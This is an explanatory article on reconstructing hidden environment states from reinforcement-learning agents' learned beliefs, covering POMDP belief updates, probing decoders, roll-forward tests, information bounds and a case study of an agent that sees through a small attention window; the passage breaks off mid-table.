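# Reconstructing the hidden state from an agent's beliefs to check what its world model has captured

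## What does it mean to reconstruct a hidden state from an agent's beliefs?

Reconstructing a hidden state means turning an artificial agent's internal numbers into an explicit estimate of its surroundings, including the parts it cannot currently observe, and comparing that estimate with the truth. The agent is typically a neural network that plays a game, controls a simulated robot or finds its way through a maze. It observes only part of its environment at a time, so to act well it generally has to keep a running estimate of the rest. The simulator holds the complete state, so an experimenter with access to both the agent and the simulator can check the estimate object by object, for example by comparing the estimated position of an enemy or a door with its real position.

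McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, give the example of a robot that turns away from a moving cart and must still know where the cart has gone. The camera no longer shows the cart, so the robot has to infer the cart's position from what it saw earlier, its own movements since, and some knowledge of how carts move.

### Hidden state, observation and exact belief

Researchers usually describe such situations as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected it to work in artificial intelligence. At each step the environment is in a hidden state s, which is its full condition at that moment. The agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), the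 transition function, and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). A POMDP also includes a reward, a number that the agent should accumulate, but it matters here only as the usual measure of good behaviour. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next, such as a moving object's heading as well as its position.

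The agent never receives s. It has only its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Many hidden states can fit the same history h of observations and actions. Kaelbling and her co-authors imagine a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Storing only the likelier floor would discard the robot's uncertainty, which affects what it should do, since a lost robot may do better to read a sign than to drive on. They therefore use a probability distribution over all states. This distribution is called the exact belief, b(s) = Pr(s | h), where "belief" means the probability of each hidden state s given the history and doesn't imply that the agent has thoughts or convictions.

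Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old one after each action and observation:

b′(s′) = ( O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries probability forward from each old state to the states that can follow it. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the actual observation was likely, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula uses the old belief but not the history before it. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, earlier observations and actions add no information about the current state.

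A corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right, illustrates both halves of the formula. An enemy moves one cell per step in the direction it faces. The agent sees the enemy in cell 2 but cannot tell its heading. Left and right are equally likely, so the belief assigns probability ½ each to "cell 2, heading left" and "cell 2, heading right". The enemy then moves one step unseen. The transition function moves the left-heading half of the belief to cell 1 and the right-heading half to cell 3. Before the enemy moves again, the agent looks at cell 1 and finds it empty. That observation has probability 0 if the enemy is in cell 1 and probability 1 if it is in cell 3, so the two products are 0 and ½. Dividing each by their sum, ½, gives a probability of 0 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 3.

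| Belief about the enemy's position | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the enemy in cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one unseen step | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| After a look at an empty cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent is now certain that the enemy is in cell 3 and heading right, though it has never seen the enemy there. It would be less sure with a sensor that missed a present enemy one time in ten. The products would then be 0.05 and 0.5, and the belief would put about 9% on cell 1 and 91% on cell 3.

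### From the exact belief to a learned one

The exact calculation requires T and O, which an agent that learns from experience does not have, and it becomes intractable when the states are very numerous or continuous. Such an agent commonly relies on a recurrent neural network, which keeps a vector of numbers z and revises it at every step:

zₜ = u(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

This vector is the learned belief. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the exact belief is also computed from its own previous value, the last action and the new observation. But the two share only the form of this update. The entries of z have no labels, and the equation doesn't require them to be probabilities.

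An agent's world model is the part that revises z and predicts what follows from actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, but the narrow sense above is enough for checking an agent's beliefs.

Suppose the network is trained to predict future observations from past observations and actions. The exact belief would be enough for this task, since, as *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) explains, any prediction about the future can be computed from it. To expect z to resemble the exact belief, we also need an argument that a network that predicts well must represent something like it.

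In the corridor, suppose the agent watches the enemy step from cell 1 to cell 2 in one episode and from cell 3 to cell 2 in another. The last observation is the same in both, an enemy in cell 2. But if the agent looks at cell 3 one step later, it will see the enemy in the first episode and an empty cell in the second. A network whose z is identical after the two histories has to give the same forecast for both. If it guesses "enemy" with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first episode and 1 − p in the second, an average of one half. A network that remembered the enemy's direction would always be right.

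*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves the general version. Let m be the probability of drawing a pair of histories that the agent's memory merges, together with a test on which they call for opposite bets, and let γ be the least distance of the correct probabilities from one half. Then the agent's average shortfall, as a fraction of the best achievable success, is at least m · c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). In the corridor, every draw is such a pair and γ approaches ½, so the bound approaches one half, matching the direct count. A small shortfall therefore rules out a memory that merges many histories calling for opposite bets.

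*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) claims that a representation that can predict the probability of any future observation, under any sequence of actions, contains all information about the belief. This holds only for differences that can show up in some future observation. Suppose the enemy in the corridor wears one of two badges, which no sensor ever registers. The exact belief, defined over complete states, still assigns a probability to each badge, but a representation can predict perfectly without encoding the badge at all. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its definitions by treating two histories as equivalent whenever they give the same predictions.

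A real network may hold even less information, because its training never covers "any sequence of actions". In an example from Baltieri and his co-authors, one action resets a hidden bit at random, another leaves it unchanged, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit each time. Arbitrarily long runs without a reset would produce infinitely many beliefs. A controller that always resets after at most two steps without one produces only finitely many, so a model fitted to its experience can be correspondingly small. The form of the question also matters. Nayebi shows that even perfect yes-or-no bets do not in general reveal the underlying probabilities, because a network that only has to name the likelier outcome can treat 60% and 90% alike. An agent with purely short-sighted goals does not need an accurate world model either.

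Training on reward favors a narrower set of information than training on prediction does. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward in a T-shaped maze, where the agent must remember a sign shown at the start of a 50-cell corridor to turn the right way at the end. They measured how much information the network's vector held about the exact belief, and the best agents reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67. They then added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task but that the agent observed with noise. Over training, information about the relevant variables rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. With four irrelevant variables, however, the vector still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them.

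### Three outputs that look alike

A network with a learned belief can produce several kinds of output that are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent has just looked at cell 1 and found it empty. If the network outputs an image of the empty cell, it is reproducing what the agent just saw. If it outputs an image of the enemy in cell 4, to show what the agent will see if it looks there after the next step, it is predicting an observation. If it outputs "enemy in cell 3, now", it is reconstructing what the agent cannot see. Only this last output estimates the hidden state, and "reconstruction" below always refers to this kind of estimate.

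In machine learning, a "reconstruction loss" usually rewards a network for reproducing its own input rather than the hidden state. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) classes the agent DreamerV3 as reconstruction-based in this sense. A network can reproduce the current image without any memory. Predicting observations is more demanding, but each prediction tests only what is about to come into view, and its score depends both on knowing where things are and on drawing them correctly.

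In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) kept predicting observations separate from reconstructing the hidden state. One of their networks formed its learned belief by predicting the next camera frame. A separate network, the decoder, estimated the positions of the agent and objects from that belief, and training the decoder did not alter the belief. McMillen and Yilmaz make a similar separation for FloWM, a world model that stores its surroundings in a grid of learned features. FloWM draws camera frames from the cells in view, while a decoder reads the positions of blocks anywhere in the room. Scores for blocks in view depend on FloWM's drawing as well as its memory, so McMillen and Yilmaz compare memories on the blocks out of view.

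### Why good behaviour is not enough

Researchers mostly judge agents by reward. Guo and colleagues call this the black-box approach, and contrast it with a glass-box approach that uses the learned belief directly to predict the true state. Reward is a poor guide to the belief because different beliefs can lead to the same behavior. If the agent in the corridor retreats through a door whenever it loses sight of the enemy, it survives whether its network has tracked the enemy to cell 3 or kept no information about it. An agent with an accurate belief may also earn little reward because it chooses its actions badly.

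Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a third world model, LeWM, on three simple control tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and had it update its learned belief without new observations, then compared the result with the belief it formed when it did receive them. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even where the two beliefs diverged within a few steps. Part of the explanation is that TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks had been compensating for an inaccurate model. When the researchers removed these networks and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance dropped sharply in the pendulum and cart tasks with camera input. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and accuracy after 30 steps was −0.11, which was not statistically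 distinguishable from zero. Three deliberately easy environments cannot show how common the problem is, but they are enough to show that high reward does not guarantee an accurate world model.

We can draw stronger conclusions from an agent that succeeds across a very wide range of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a sufficiently general agent's choices can be used to recover its environment's transition probabilities. The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as an action having a certain effect at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A near-optimal agent must lean towards the likelier goal whenever the odds are clearly uneven, so one can estimate the probability by varying k and observing the agent's choices. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

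The premise requires far more than a high score on one task, because the agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success probability for every goal of a given length. Nayebi adds that the result assumes fully observed goals. When the agent and its goals depend only on observations, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length, so low error no longer identifies the dynamics without further assumptions. Transition probabilities also describe how the environment behaves in general, not where a particular agent believes a particular enemy is at step 40 of an episode.

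## How is the reconstruction made and scored?

A decoder learns from examples, and the simulator can supply as many as it needs, because it records the true state at every step. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the world model on what the agent itself receives, leaving out the true state.
2. Freeze the world model, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Run it through many episodes, saving the learned belief z and the true state s at every step.
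4. Train a second network, the decoder, to estimate s from z.
5. Test the decoder on episodes that played no part in its training.

The decoder is typically small and the data plentiful. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps in each environment and trained a separate network with two hidden layers for each quantity in the state. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, fitted their decoders to about 1.2 million pairs of beliefs and states. Their models had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, or the next view of a flat world with two moving discs. For continuous quantities, such as a disc's position, they trained the decoder to minimize the average squared error. For categories, such as whether a square of the board is empty, the decoder gave each option a probability, and they trained it with the cross-entropy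 loss, which is high when the true option gets a low probability.

The recorded episodes should cover more than the situations the agent's policy favors, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider let a random policy choose the actions. In case the random episodes were too unusual to be a fair test, they repeated the analysis on episodes generated by each model's own controller, and their main conclusions held.

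The test should also hold out whole episodes, because neighboring steps of one episode are nearly identical. If some steps went into training and others into the test, the decoder could match a test step to similar training steps and output their door position, even if z contained no information about the door. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) avoids this by splitting 10,000 episodes of a cube-moving task into 9,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, keeping all clips from an episode in the same set.

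### Keeping the decoder's training out of the belief

A network learns by using the gradient of its loss to adjust its weights so that the loss falls. The decoder's loss depends on its own weights and, through z, on the world model's weights. If the gradient flows back to the world model, the world model learns to make the true state easy to read. For example, an agent that had discarded a door's position because its training didn't require it would begin to store that position. The decoder would then recover the position, but only because the decoder's loss had trained the world model to store it.

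The glass-box approach of Guo and colleagues blocks this gradient. Azar and colleagues used the same approach to follow an agent while it was still learning. Their agent explored a world of five rooms on a grid of 19 × 19 cells, of which it saw only the 5 × 5 around it. A decoder with one hidden layer of 64 units assigned a probability to each of the 361 cells, and they scored it with what they call the discovery loss:

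L = −ln p̂(s | z)

Here p̂(s | z) is the probability that the decoder gave to the true state. The loss is 0 when the decoder is certain of the right cell and ln 361, about 5.9, when it spreads probability evenly over all 361 cells. Azar and colleagues computed the loss separately for each object.

The discovery loss depends on exploration as well as memory. In one experiment, one room held a stationary object and another held an object that jumped to a random cell at every step. An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors saw the jumping object on about 158 of 400 steps and almost never saw the stationary one, so it could not have known exactly where the stationary object was, however good its memory. The best agent that Azar and colleagues designed first saw the stationary object after about 41 steps on average, and its discovery loss for it was less than a tenth of the best competing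 method's.

Even when the gradient is blocked, a decoder trained alongside the agent must learn to read a belief that keeps changing. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, decoded top-down maps from agents that saw only a first-person view. The error of these maps varied significantly while an agent was still learning from reward. They suggest that reward training may have altered the belief, or that the way the belief encoded the map may have changed faster than the decoder could follow. Freezing the belief before training the decoder removes this ambiguity.

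Some researchers do let the decoder's gradient into the agent, or train agent and decoder as one system, as with an agent that sees through a small attention window. This is sensible if the aim is to build an agent with a good map, but it gives weaker evidence about what an agent would have stored unprompted. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained LeWM for five more epochs (passes through the data) with an added output that predicted the true state and sent its gradient into the encoder. They did not count better decoding as a result, because this setup nearly guaranteed it. They also trained a control for the same five epochs without the added output. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the decoded error of the model's one-step predictions fell by 42% with the added output and by 40% without it, so nearly all of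 the gain came from longer training.

### Rolling the belief forward

Decoding z after each new observation can hide a bad model of how things move. Suppose the enemy in a long corridor moves one cell per step, but the world model predicts two. As long as the agent sees the enemy, each observation corrects the mistake and the decoded position is right. If the observations stop, the estimate is one cell too far ahead after one step and five cells after five.

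Roll-forward produces this situation on purpose. The experimenter starts from the learned belief at step t and updates it from actions alone:

ẑₜ = zₜ,  ẑₜ₊ₖ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ)

The world model uses the function f to predict its own next belief, and the decoder D turns each predicted belief ẑ into an estimated state. The actions come from a recorded episode, so the true state is available for every step. In Gregor and colleagues' agent, f is a separate recurrent network that starts from the agent's belief and receives only the agent's actions. McMillen and Yilmaz gave FloWM 70 camera frames and then 70 actions without frames. At each step without a frame, the decoder had to identify the exact cell of every block on a 33 × 33 grid, where a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

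Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show what rolling beliefs forward adds with an artificial world model for the pole on a cart. They used the true state as the belief and the simulator as the dynamics, then added noise to the dynamics. The decoder still recovered the state perfectly from beliefs formed with observations, but the rolled-forward beliefs and the reward from planning both got worse. The difference is smaller for an object that is moving while out of view, because even ordinary decoding then requires the model to have kept updating its position. Rolling forward requires this for everything in the environment.

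When a rolled-forward reconstruction is wrong, the fault may lie in the dynamics, in the encoding or in the decoder. Cheung and He separate the dynamics from the rest by applying one frozen decoder to two inputs. These are z, which the network forms from the real next observation, and ẑ, which it predicts:

E_repr = d(D(zₜ₊₁), sₜ₊₁)
E_pred = d(D(ẑₜ₊₁), sₜ₊₁)
E_excess = E_pred − E_repr

The distance d is the squared error in each quantity, divided by that quantity's variance and then averaged. If the prediction is perfect, ẑ equals z and E_excess is zero, however poor the decoder is. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, E_repr was 0.244 and E_excess was only 0.0007. Almost all the error was present before any prediction, so the test could reveal little about the dynamics. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the same idea to images, placing the image decoded from the real future belief beside the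 one decoded from the predicted belief.

Over long horizons, a rolled-forward belief may also drift outside the range of beliefs the decoder was trained on, which were formed with observations. The decoder's output can then be wrong even if the belief still contains the right information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore relied mainly on comparing ẑ directly with z, without a decoder. Across models and environments, this score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the score computed with the decoder. The direct comparison can't replace decoding, because a model that turned every observation into the same vector would predict its own beliefs perfectly even though they contained no information about the environment.

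### How much information a loss guarantees

Unlike accuracy and squared error, the cross-entropy loss gives a lower limit on how much information the belief contains about the hidden state. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derived this limit for language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, and the same mathematics applies to agents.

Let S be the part of the hidden state in question, such as an enemy's cell, and B the learned belief. The entropy H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) measures, in bits, how uncertain S is before anyone consults the belief. The conditional entropy H(S | B) is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of B. The difference is the information that B holds about S:

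I(S; B) = H(S) − H(S | B)

We can't compute H(S | B) directly, because it requires the correct probabilities p(s | b) for every belief b. The decoder supplies only its own estimate, q(s | b). Its expected loss is

L = E[−log₂ q(S | B)] = H(S | B) + E[KL(p(· | B) ‖ q(· | B))]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for using q in place of p. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore never smaller than H(S | B), which gives

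I(S; B) ≥ H(S) − L

If the enemy is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, H(S) is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A decoder with a loss of 1 bit on unseen episodes then shows that the belief holds at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits about the enemy's cell, enough to narrow 16 cells down to two. If a better decoder reaches 0.5 bits on the same frozen belief, the lower bound rises to 3.5 bits.

Overconfidence weakens the guarantee. Suppose that, given the belief, the most likely cell has probability one half and the other 15 cells share the rest equally. A decoder that outputs these probabilities has a loss of 2.95 bits, which guarantees 1.05 bits of information. Another decoder picks the same cell but always gives it 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly. It is right just as often, but its loss is 3.69 bits, which guarantees only 0.31 bits. If it were overconfident enough, its loss would exceed 4 bits and the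 guarantee would be negative, which is useless because information is never below zero.

The bound requires that the loss come from unseen episodes and that H(S) describe the episodes in the test. A decoder that has memorized its training data can have a loss below H(S | B) on that data. If the enemy is always in one of two cells, with equal probability, H(S) is 1 bit, so a loss of 1 bit does not guarantee that the belief holds any information about the enemy's position. A low loss is impressive only if a decoder without the belief would do worse. Losses computed with natural logarithms, as Azar and colleagues do, are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

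### Why a failed reconstruction proves less than a successful one

A low loss shows that the belief contains the information, but a high loss can mean either that the belief lacks it or that the decoder can't extract it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated the second possibility by scrambling the true state with a nonlinear but reversible function, which preserves all the information. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state perfectly, but a linear decoder performed poorly.

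Gregor and colleagues had the same problem with a real agent. They compared a memory that stores every past vector in its own slot with one that merges new information into what it already holds. The maps decoded from the slot memory were worse. But because the slots keep everything, they think the map information was probably there and their decoder could not extract it.

Their slot memory also shows why "the information is present" is a modest claim. A plain recording of all observations and actions involves no inference, yet it holds as much information about the hidden state as any belief computed from it can. Pimentel and colleagues prove the equivalent result for language, that a network's representation of a sentence can't hold more information about its grammar than the sentence does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) objects that this kind of measure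 describes a theoretical limit and ignores how easily the information can be extracted with limited data. The objection matters for agents because an agent's own policy is also limited in what it can extract. Gregor and colleagues conclude that a belief should be a compact summary in an accessible form.

Decoded pictures call for the same caution. *LePlanner* (2026) tests its image decoders on unseen episodes before drawing conclusions from their output. Its PushT decoder had an error 3.7 times lower than drawing the average image would give. That was enough to locate the block and the pusher, but not to treat blur as evidence about the world model. An object that appears in a picture may also be an artifact of the decoder. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), decoded roll-forwards of PushT keep the T-shaped block in the right place but almost completely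 lose the distracting objects. In a lifting task, a distracting block sometimes appears in the wrong place, which the researchers attribute to the decoder. One drawn object therefore does not count as success under the bound, which requires the decoder to be right on average over many unseen episodes.

### Choosing a score

Many reconstructions are images or maps, and the simplest score for these is the average squared difference between each pixel and the true one. This score works badly for small objects. The table compares three faulty reconstructions of a 64 × 64 map (4,096 pixels) where the background is 0 and a single enemy fills 2 × 2 pixels with the value 1. Tile accuracy is the share of pixels that are right after rounding to 0 or 1. Overlap is the number of pixels marked as enemy in both the true and reconstructed maps, divided by the number marked in at least one.

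| Reconstruction | Squared pixel error | Tile accuracy | Overlap for the enemy | Error in the enemy's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missing, all else exact | 0.0010 | 99.9% | 0 | No position to compare |
| Enemy two pixels too far right, all else exact | 0.0020 | 99.8% | 0 | 2 pixels |
| Enemy in the right place, every pixel off by 0.05 | 0.0025 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The map without the enemy has the lowest squared pixel error of these maps. Drawing the enemy slightly out of place produces twice as much error as leaving it out, because the map is then wrong both where the enemy is and where it was drawn. Tile accuracy ranks the faint but correct map first, but only by a small margin. Overlap identifies the failure, but gives a near miss the same score as a complete omission. Only the position error measures how near the miss was, and it needs a separate count of the objects that the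 decoder didn't draw.

Whether a pixel error is small therefore depends on the size of the object. *LePlanner* reports an accuracy for its TwoRooms decoder that corresponds to a squared error of about 0.000003, for images of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Omitting one full-contrast pixel from every image would add 0.00002, about six times as much, so the decoder can't be routinely losing a visible object. The map errors of Gregor and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their best design reduced the error from about 160 to about 117, and its maps are visibly more detailed, but we can't tell from the error alone which buildings the belief had gained.

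Squared error also handles uncertainty poorly. In the four-cell corridor, after one unseen step, the enemy was equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3. The single position with the lowest expected squared error is the average, cell 2, where the enemy can't be. In an image, the same effect produces two faint enemies. Predicting a probability for each cell avoids this problem. For a large outdoor terrain, Gregor and colleagues instead trained a model that draws several different maps from one belief. Ideally, the maps differ where the belief is uncertain and nowhere else.

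Scoring each object or quantity separately is the most informative way to check what an agent has modelled. *H-JEPA* (2026) divides the squared error for each entity by that entity's variance, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. In one of its environments, a simulated ant walks through a maze, with two numbers giving its position and 27 describing its body. If a belief captured the body perfectly and the position not at all, the average error over all 29 numbers would be 2/29, or about 0.07, which would look excellent even though the error for position alone would be 1.

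Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used this method and found that models usually captured velocity less accurately than position. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a decoder trained on shuffled states. In most conditions, errors were 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. Models that learned from camera images did worse on velocity than models that received the state directly. When they cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three frames to one on the pole-and-cart task, the velocity error rose from about 10% to about 130%, as one would expect, since a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

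## What did reconstructions reveal about an agent that sees through a small window?

An agent that sees less at once has to reconstruct more of the scene from memory. In *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, Sahni and Isbell (2021) built an agent that sees a game only through a small square window, which it can place anywhere on the image. The agent has to assemble a map of the whole scene from successive glimpses. The researchers drew this map at several points in training and compared it with the true scene. In the simpler of their two games, the map captured the walls first and the moving enemies last.

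In both games the agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and enemies. One is a small gridworld whose enemies travel in straight lines and bounce off whatever they hit. Du and Narasimhan (2019) designed the other in *Task-Agnostic Dynamics Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Sahni and Isbell call it PhysEnv and describe about ten boxes and circles moving around a room with up to three inner walls, at speeds that differ from episode to episode. The agent earns a point when it reaches the goal, which then reappears at a random place. If the agent collides with something, it loses a point and the episode ends.

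The PhysEnv image measures 84 × 84 pixels and the window 21 × 21, so the agent sees 6.25% of the image at a time. It gets one glimpse per step, then it must move and the game continues. One learner, the glimpse agent, places the window, and another, the game agent, chooses the moves. Both choose using the memory map and never receive the full image.

### How the memory map works

Sahni had introduced the map in a 2020 workshop paper with Shray Bansal and Isbell, *Attention Driven Dynamic Memory Maps*. The map, μ, is a grid of learned features with the same layout as the scene, so the features in its top left corner describe the top left corner of the image. In PhysEnv it has 21 × 21 positions, one for each 4 × 4 block of pixels. It starts each episode empty, and three neural networks then fill it, update it and draw it.

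The write operation records a new observation o:

μₜʷ = Cₜ · B(W(oₜ), μₜ) + (1 − Cₜ) · μₜ

The network W encodes the observation, and B blends the result with what the map already holds. The mask C is 1 under the window and 0 everywhere else, so writing leaves the rest of the map unchanged.

The step operation moves the map forward by one time step:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + S(μₜʷ, aₜ)

The network S computes how the map should change, given its contents and the agent's action a. It works on the whole map, including the parts that the window has left. (The formula adds this change to the map from before the observation, so a new observation reaches the next map only through S.)

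The reconstruct operation is the decoder. It turns the map into an image τ of the full scene:

τₜ = R(μₜ)

Step and write correspond roughly to the two halves of the exact belief's update. Step carries the belief forward in time, and write corrects it with an observation. In the four-cell corridor, suppose two glimpses have shown the enemy moving right and it is now in cell 2. Write stores the enemy at cell 2. If the window then moves away, a well-trained S shifts the stored enemy to cell 3, and R draws it there even though no glimpse has shown it in that cell.

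Sahni and Isbell modelled S on SpatialNet, a network that Du and Narasimhan built to predict the next frame of a video. SpatialNet receives the whole frame, and it ignores the agent's actions so that one model can serve many tasks. For an agent with a small window, Sahni and Isbell had to restrict writing to the window and add a step that takes the action into account.

A map becomes outdated if nothing updates it as the scene changes. *CanViT* (2026) also collects glimpses in a spatial memory, but its developers trained and tested it on static scenes, as is usual for models that choose where to look. In *Active Vision Transformers* (2026), Fry, Kim and colleagues ran it on video and found that it did significantly worse when it carried its memory from frame to frame than when it started afresh at every frame. They trained their own model on video clips in half of the training steps, carrying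 the memory from frame to frame, which gives it the chance to learn how to handle outdated content.

### Learning from glimpses alone

Two losses train the map, and both stop at the edge of the window:

L_write = Cₜ · ‖τₜʷ − oₜ‖
L_step = Cₜ₊₁ · ‖τₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖

The write loss compares the current observation with an image that R produces just after the map records that observation, so it can be low without any memory of earlier steps. The step loss compares the next observation with an image that R produces before that observation arrives, so it tests whether the map was correct about a place before the window reached it.

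No loss covers the part of the scene outside the window, so the map learns about unobserved places only because the window returns to them. If the agent sees an enemy at step 3 and the window covers the same area again at step 9, any error at step 9 can adjust the network's behaviour at each step in between. Sahni and Isbell also add two penalties, each with a weight of 0.01, one on the size of the written features and one on the size of the change S makes. The second penalty discourages S from changing the map where nothing has moved.

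They trained the map and the glimpse agent on recorded games, without reward information. For PhysEnv they recorded 500,000 steps played by an agent they had trained earlier, because an agent moving at random died too quickly to produce useful episodes. The recordings contain full images, so the program can cut out whatever window the glimpse agent selects. They computed the losses from that window alone and used the full image to score the result.

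The decoder R learns together with W, B and S, not afterwards from a frozen belief. Its loss is unlikely to teach the map anything the agent never observed, since the targets are the agent's own glimpses. But the loss does push the map to keep whatever R needs to reconstruct the scene. The results therefore show what a memory can hold when it is trained to support reconstruction, and an agent trained only to win the game might have kept much less.

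If an enemy was missing from the picture, a new decoder trained on the frozen map could have helped show whether the map had lost the enemy or R had failed to draw it.

### Sending the window where the map is wrong

The glimpse agent earns a reward equal to half the squared error that it uncovers:

rₜ = ½ Σᵢ (sₜ,ᵢ − τₜ,ᵢ)²

Here s is the true image and the sum runs over the pixels i under the window. Suppose the map places the corridor's enemy in cell 3 when it is really in cell 4, and the window covers two cells. A window over cells 3 and 4 uncovers one false enemy and one missing enemy, so the reward is ½(1 + 1) = 1. A window over cells 1 and 2 gives no reward. Since the map learns to reduce the errors that the glimpse agent seeks, an object stops giving reward once the map predicts it well.

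Sahni and Isbell derive this reward from mutual information. They want the window's location l to tell the agent as much as possible about the next state:

I(sₜ₊₁; lₜ) = H(sₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ₊₁ | lₜ)

The first term would require averaging over every location the window could have taken, and the agent gets only one, so they set it aside. For the second, they assume that the true image is normally distributed around the reconstruction with variance 1. The log-probability of the next state is then, up to a constant, −½ Σᵢ (sₜ₊₁,ᵢ − τₜ₊₁,ᵢ)². A good location is one that makes the next reconstruction accurate. They argue that this is the place where the current reconstruction is most wrong, because a glimpse there adds new information to the map. The reward also includes a bonus for varied window positions, with a weight of 0.001. This bonus comes from a different expansion of the same mutual information,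 and they acknowledge that the combined reward is no longer mutual information.

The weak step is assuming that looking where the map is most wrong now will most improve its next prediction. Suppose an enemy jumps at random between cells 3 and 4, so the best the map can do is assign one half to each. Each glimpse then uncovers an error of ½(¼ + ¼) = ¼, however long the agent watches, and the next prediction doesn't improve. Sahni and Isbell recognise this problem, which the literature calls the "noisy TV". The jumping object in the five-room world posed the same problem. The reward suits the two games here better, because their enemies follow regular paths that a map can learn.

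### Errors for four window policies

To find out whether this reward helped, Sahni and Isbell trained the same kind of memory with three other window policies. One moves the window at random, another keeps it on the agent, and the third uses the game's own reward to learn where to place it, an approach from earlier work on visual attention. The table gives the average error per pixel between the reconstruction and the true full state.

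| Window policy | Gridworld | PhysEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for uncovering errors | 0.00555 | 0.0521 |
| Random | 0.00767 | 0.0614 |
| Rewarded by the game | 0.00827 | 0.0826 |
| Follows the agent | 0.01941 | 0.1186 |

The error-seeking window gave the lowest error in both games. Compared with that window, keeping the window fixed on the agent made the error 3.5 times as high in the gridworld and 2.3 times as high in PhysEnv. Placing it at random made the error only 38% higher in the gridworld and 18% higher in PhysEnv. Random placement eventually covers the whole scene, which is enough for anything that doesn't move.

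These averages come from a small test of 25 consecutive observations from six unseen episodes, and the table doesn't include their spread. Neighbouring steps in an episode are so alike that the effective sample size is closer to six than to the number of images. Differences of a factor of two or three are still unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of 18% could be, although the training curves also show the error-seeking window with the lowest error at the end of training in both games.

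The size of the errors is harder to interpret than their ranking. Covering the PhysEnv image takes at least 16 windows of 21 × 21 pixels. The map starts empty and R reconstructs the image before each new glimpse, so at least the first 16 of 25 reconstructions include places the agent has never seen, where even an agent with perfect memory would make errors. The averages therefore combine errors from not having looked somewhere with errors from not remembering what was there. A no-memory baseline would have shown how much of the error any reconstruction could avoid, but Sahni and Isbell compare the window policies only with one another.

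The comparison with the true state was essential, because ranking the policies by the errors the agent itself encountered gave a very different order. Sahni and Isbell also plot how much error each window uncovered on six test episodes as training went on. In both games the error-seeking window uncovered the most and the window that followed the agent uncovered the least. The following window produced the worst map of the full scene of the four, and it uncovered little error because it hardly ever moved away from the agent. Someone with access only to the agent's failed predictions would have wrongly concluded that its memory was the most accurate.

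### From walls to enemies

For the gridworld, Sahni and Isbell break the error down by object type and track how often the window covers each type. They also show the same test episode at five stages of training.

| Training iteration | Where the window goes | State of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost anywhere | Nothing matches the scene |
| 2,000 | The walls, once it has found them | Walls are improving |
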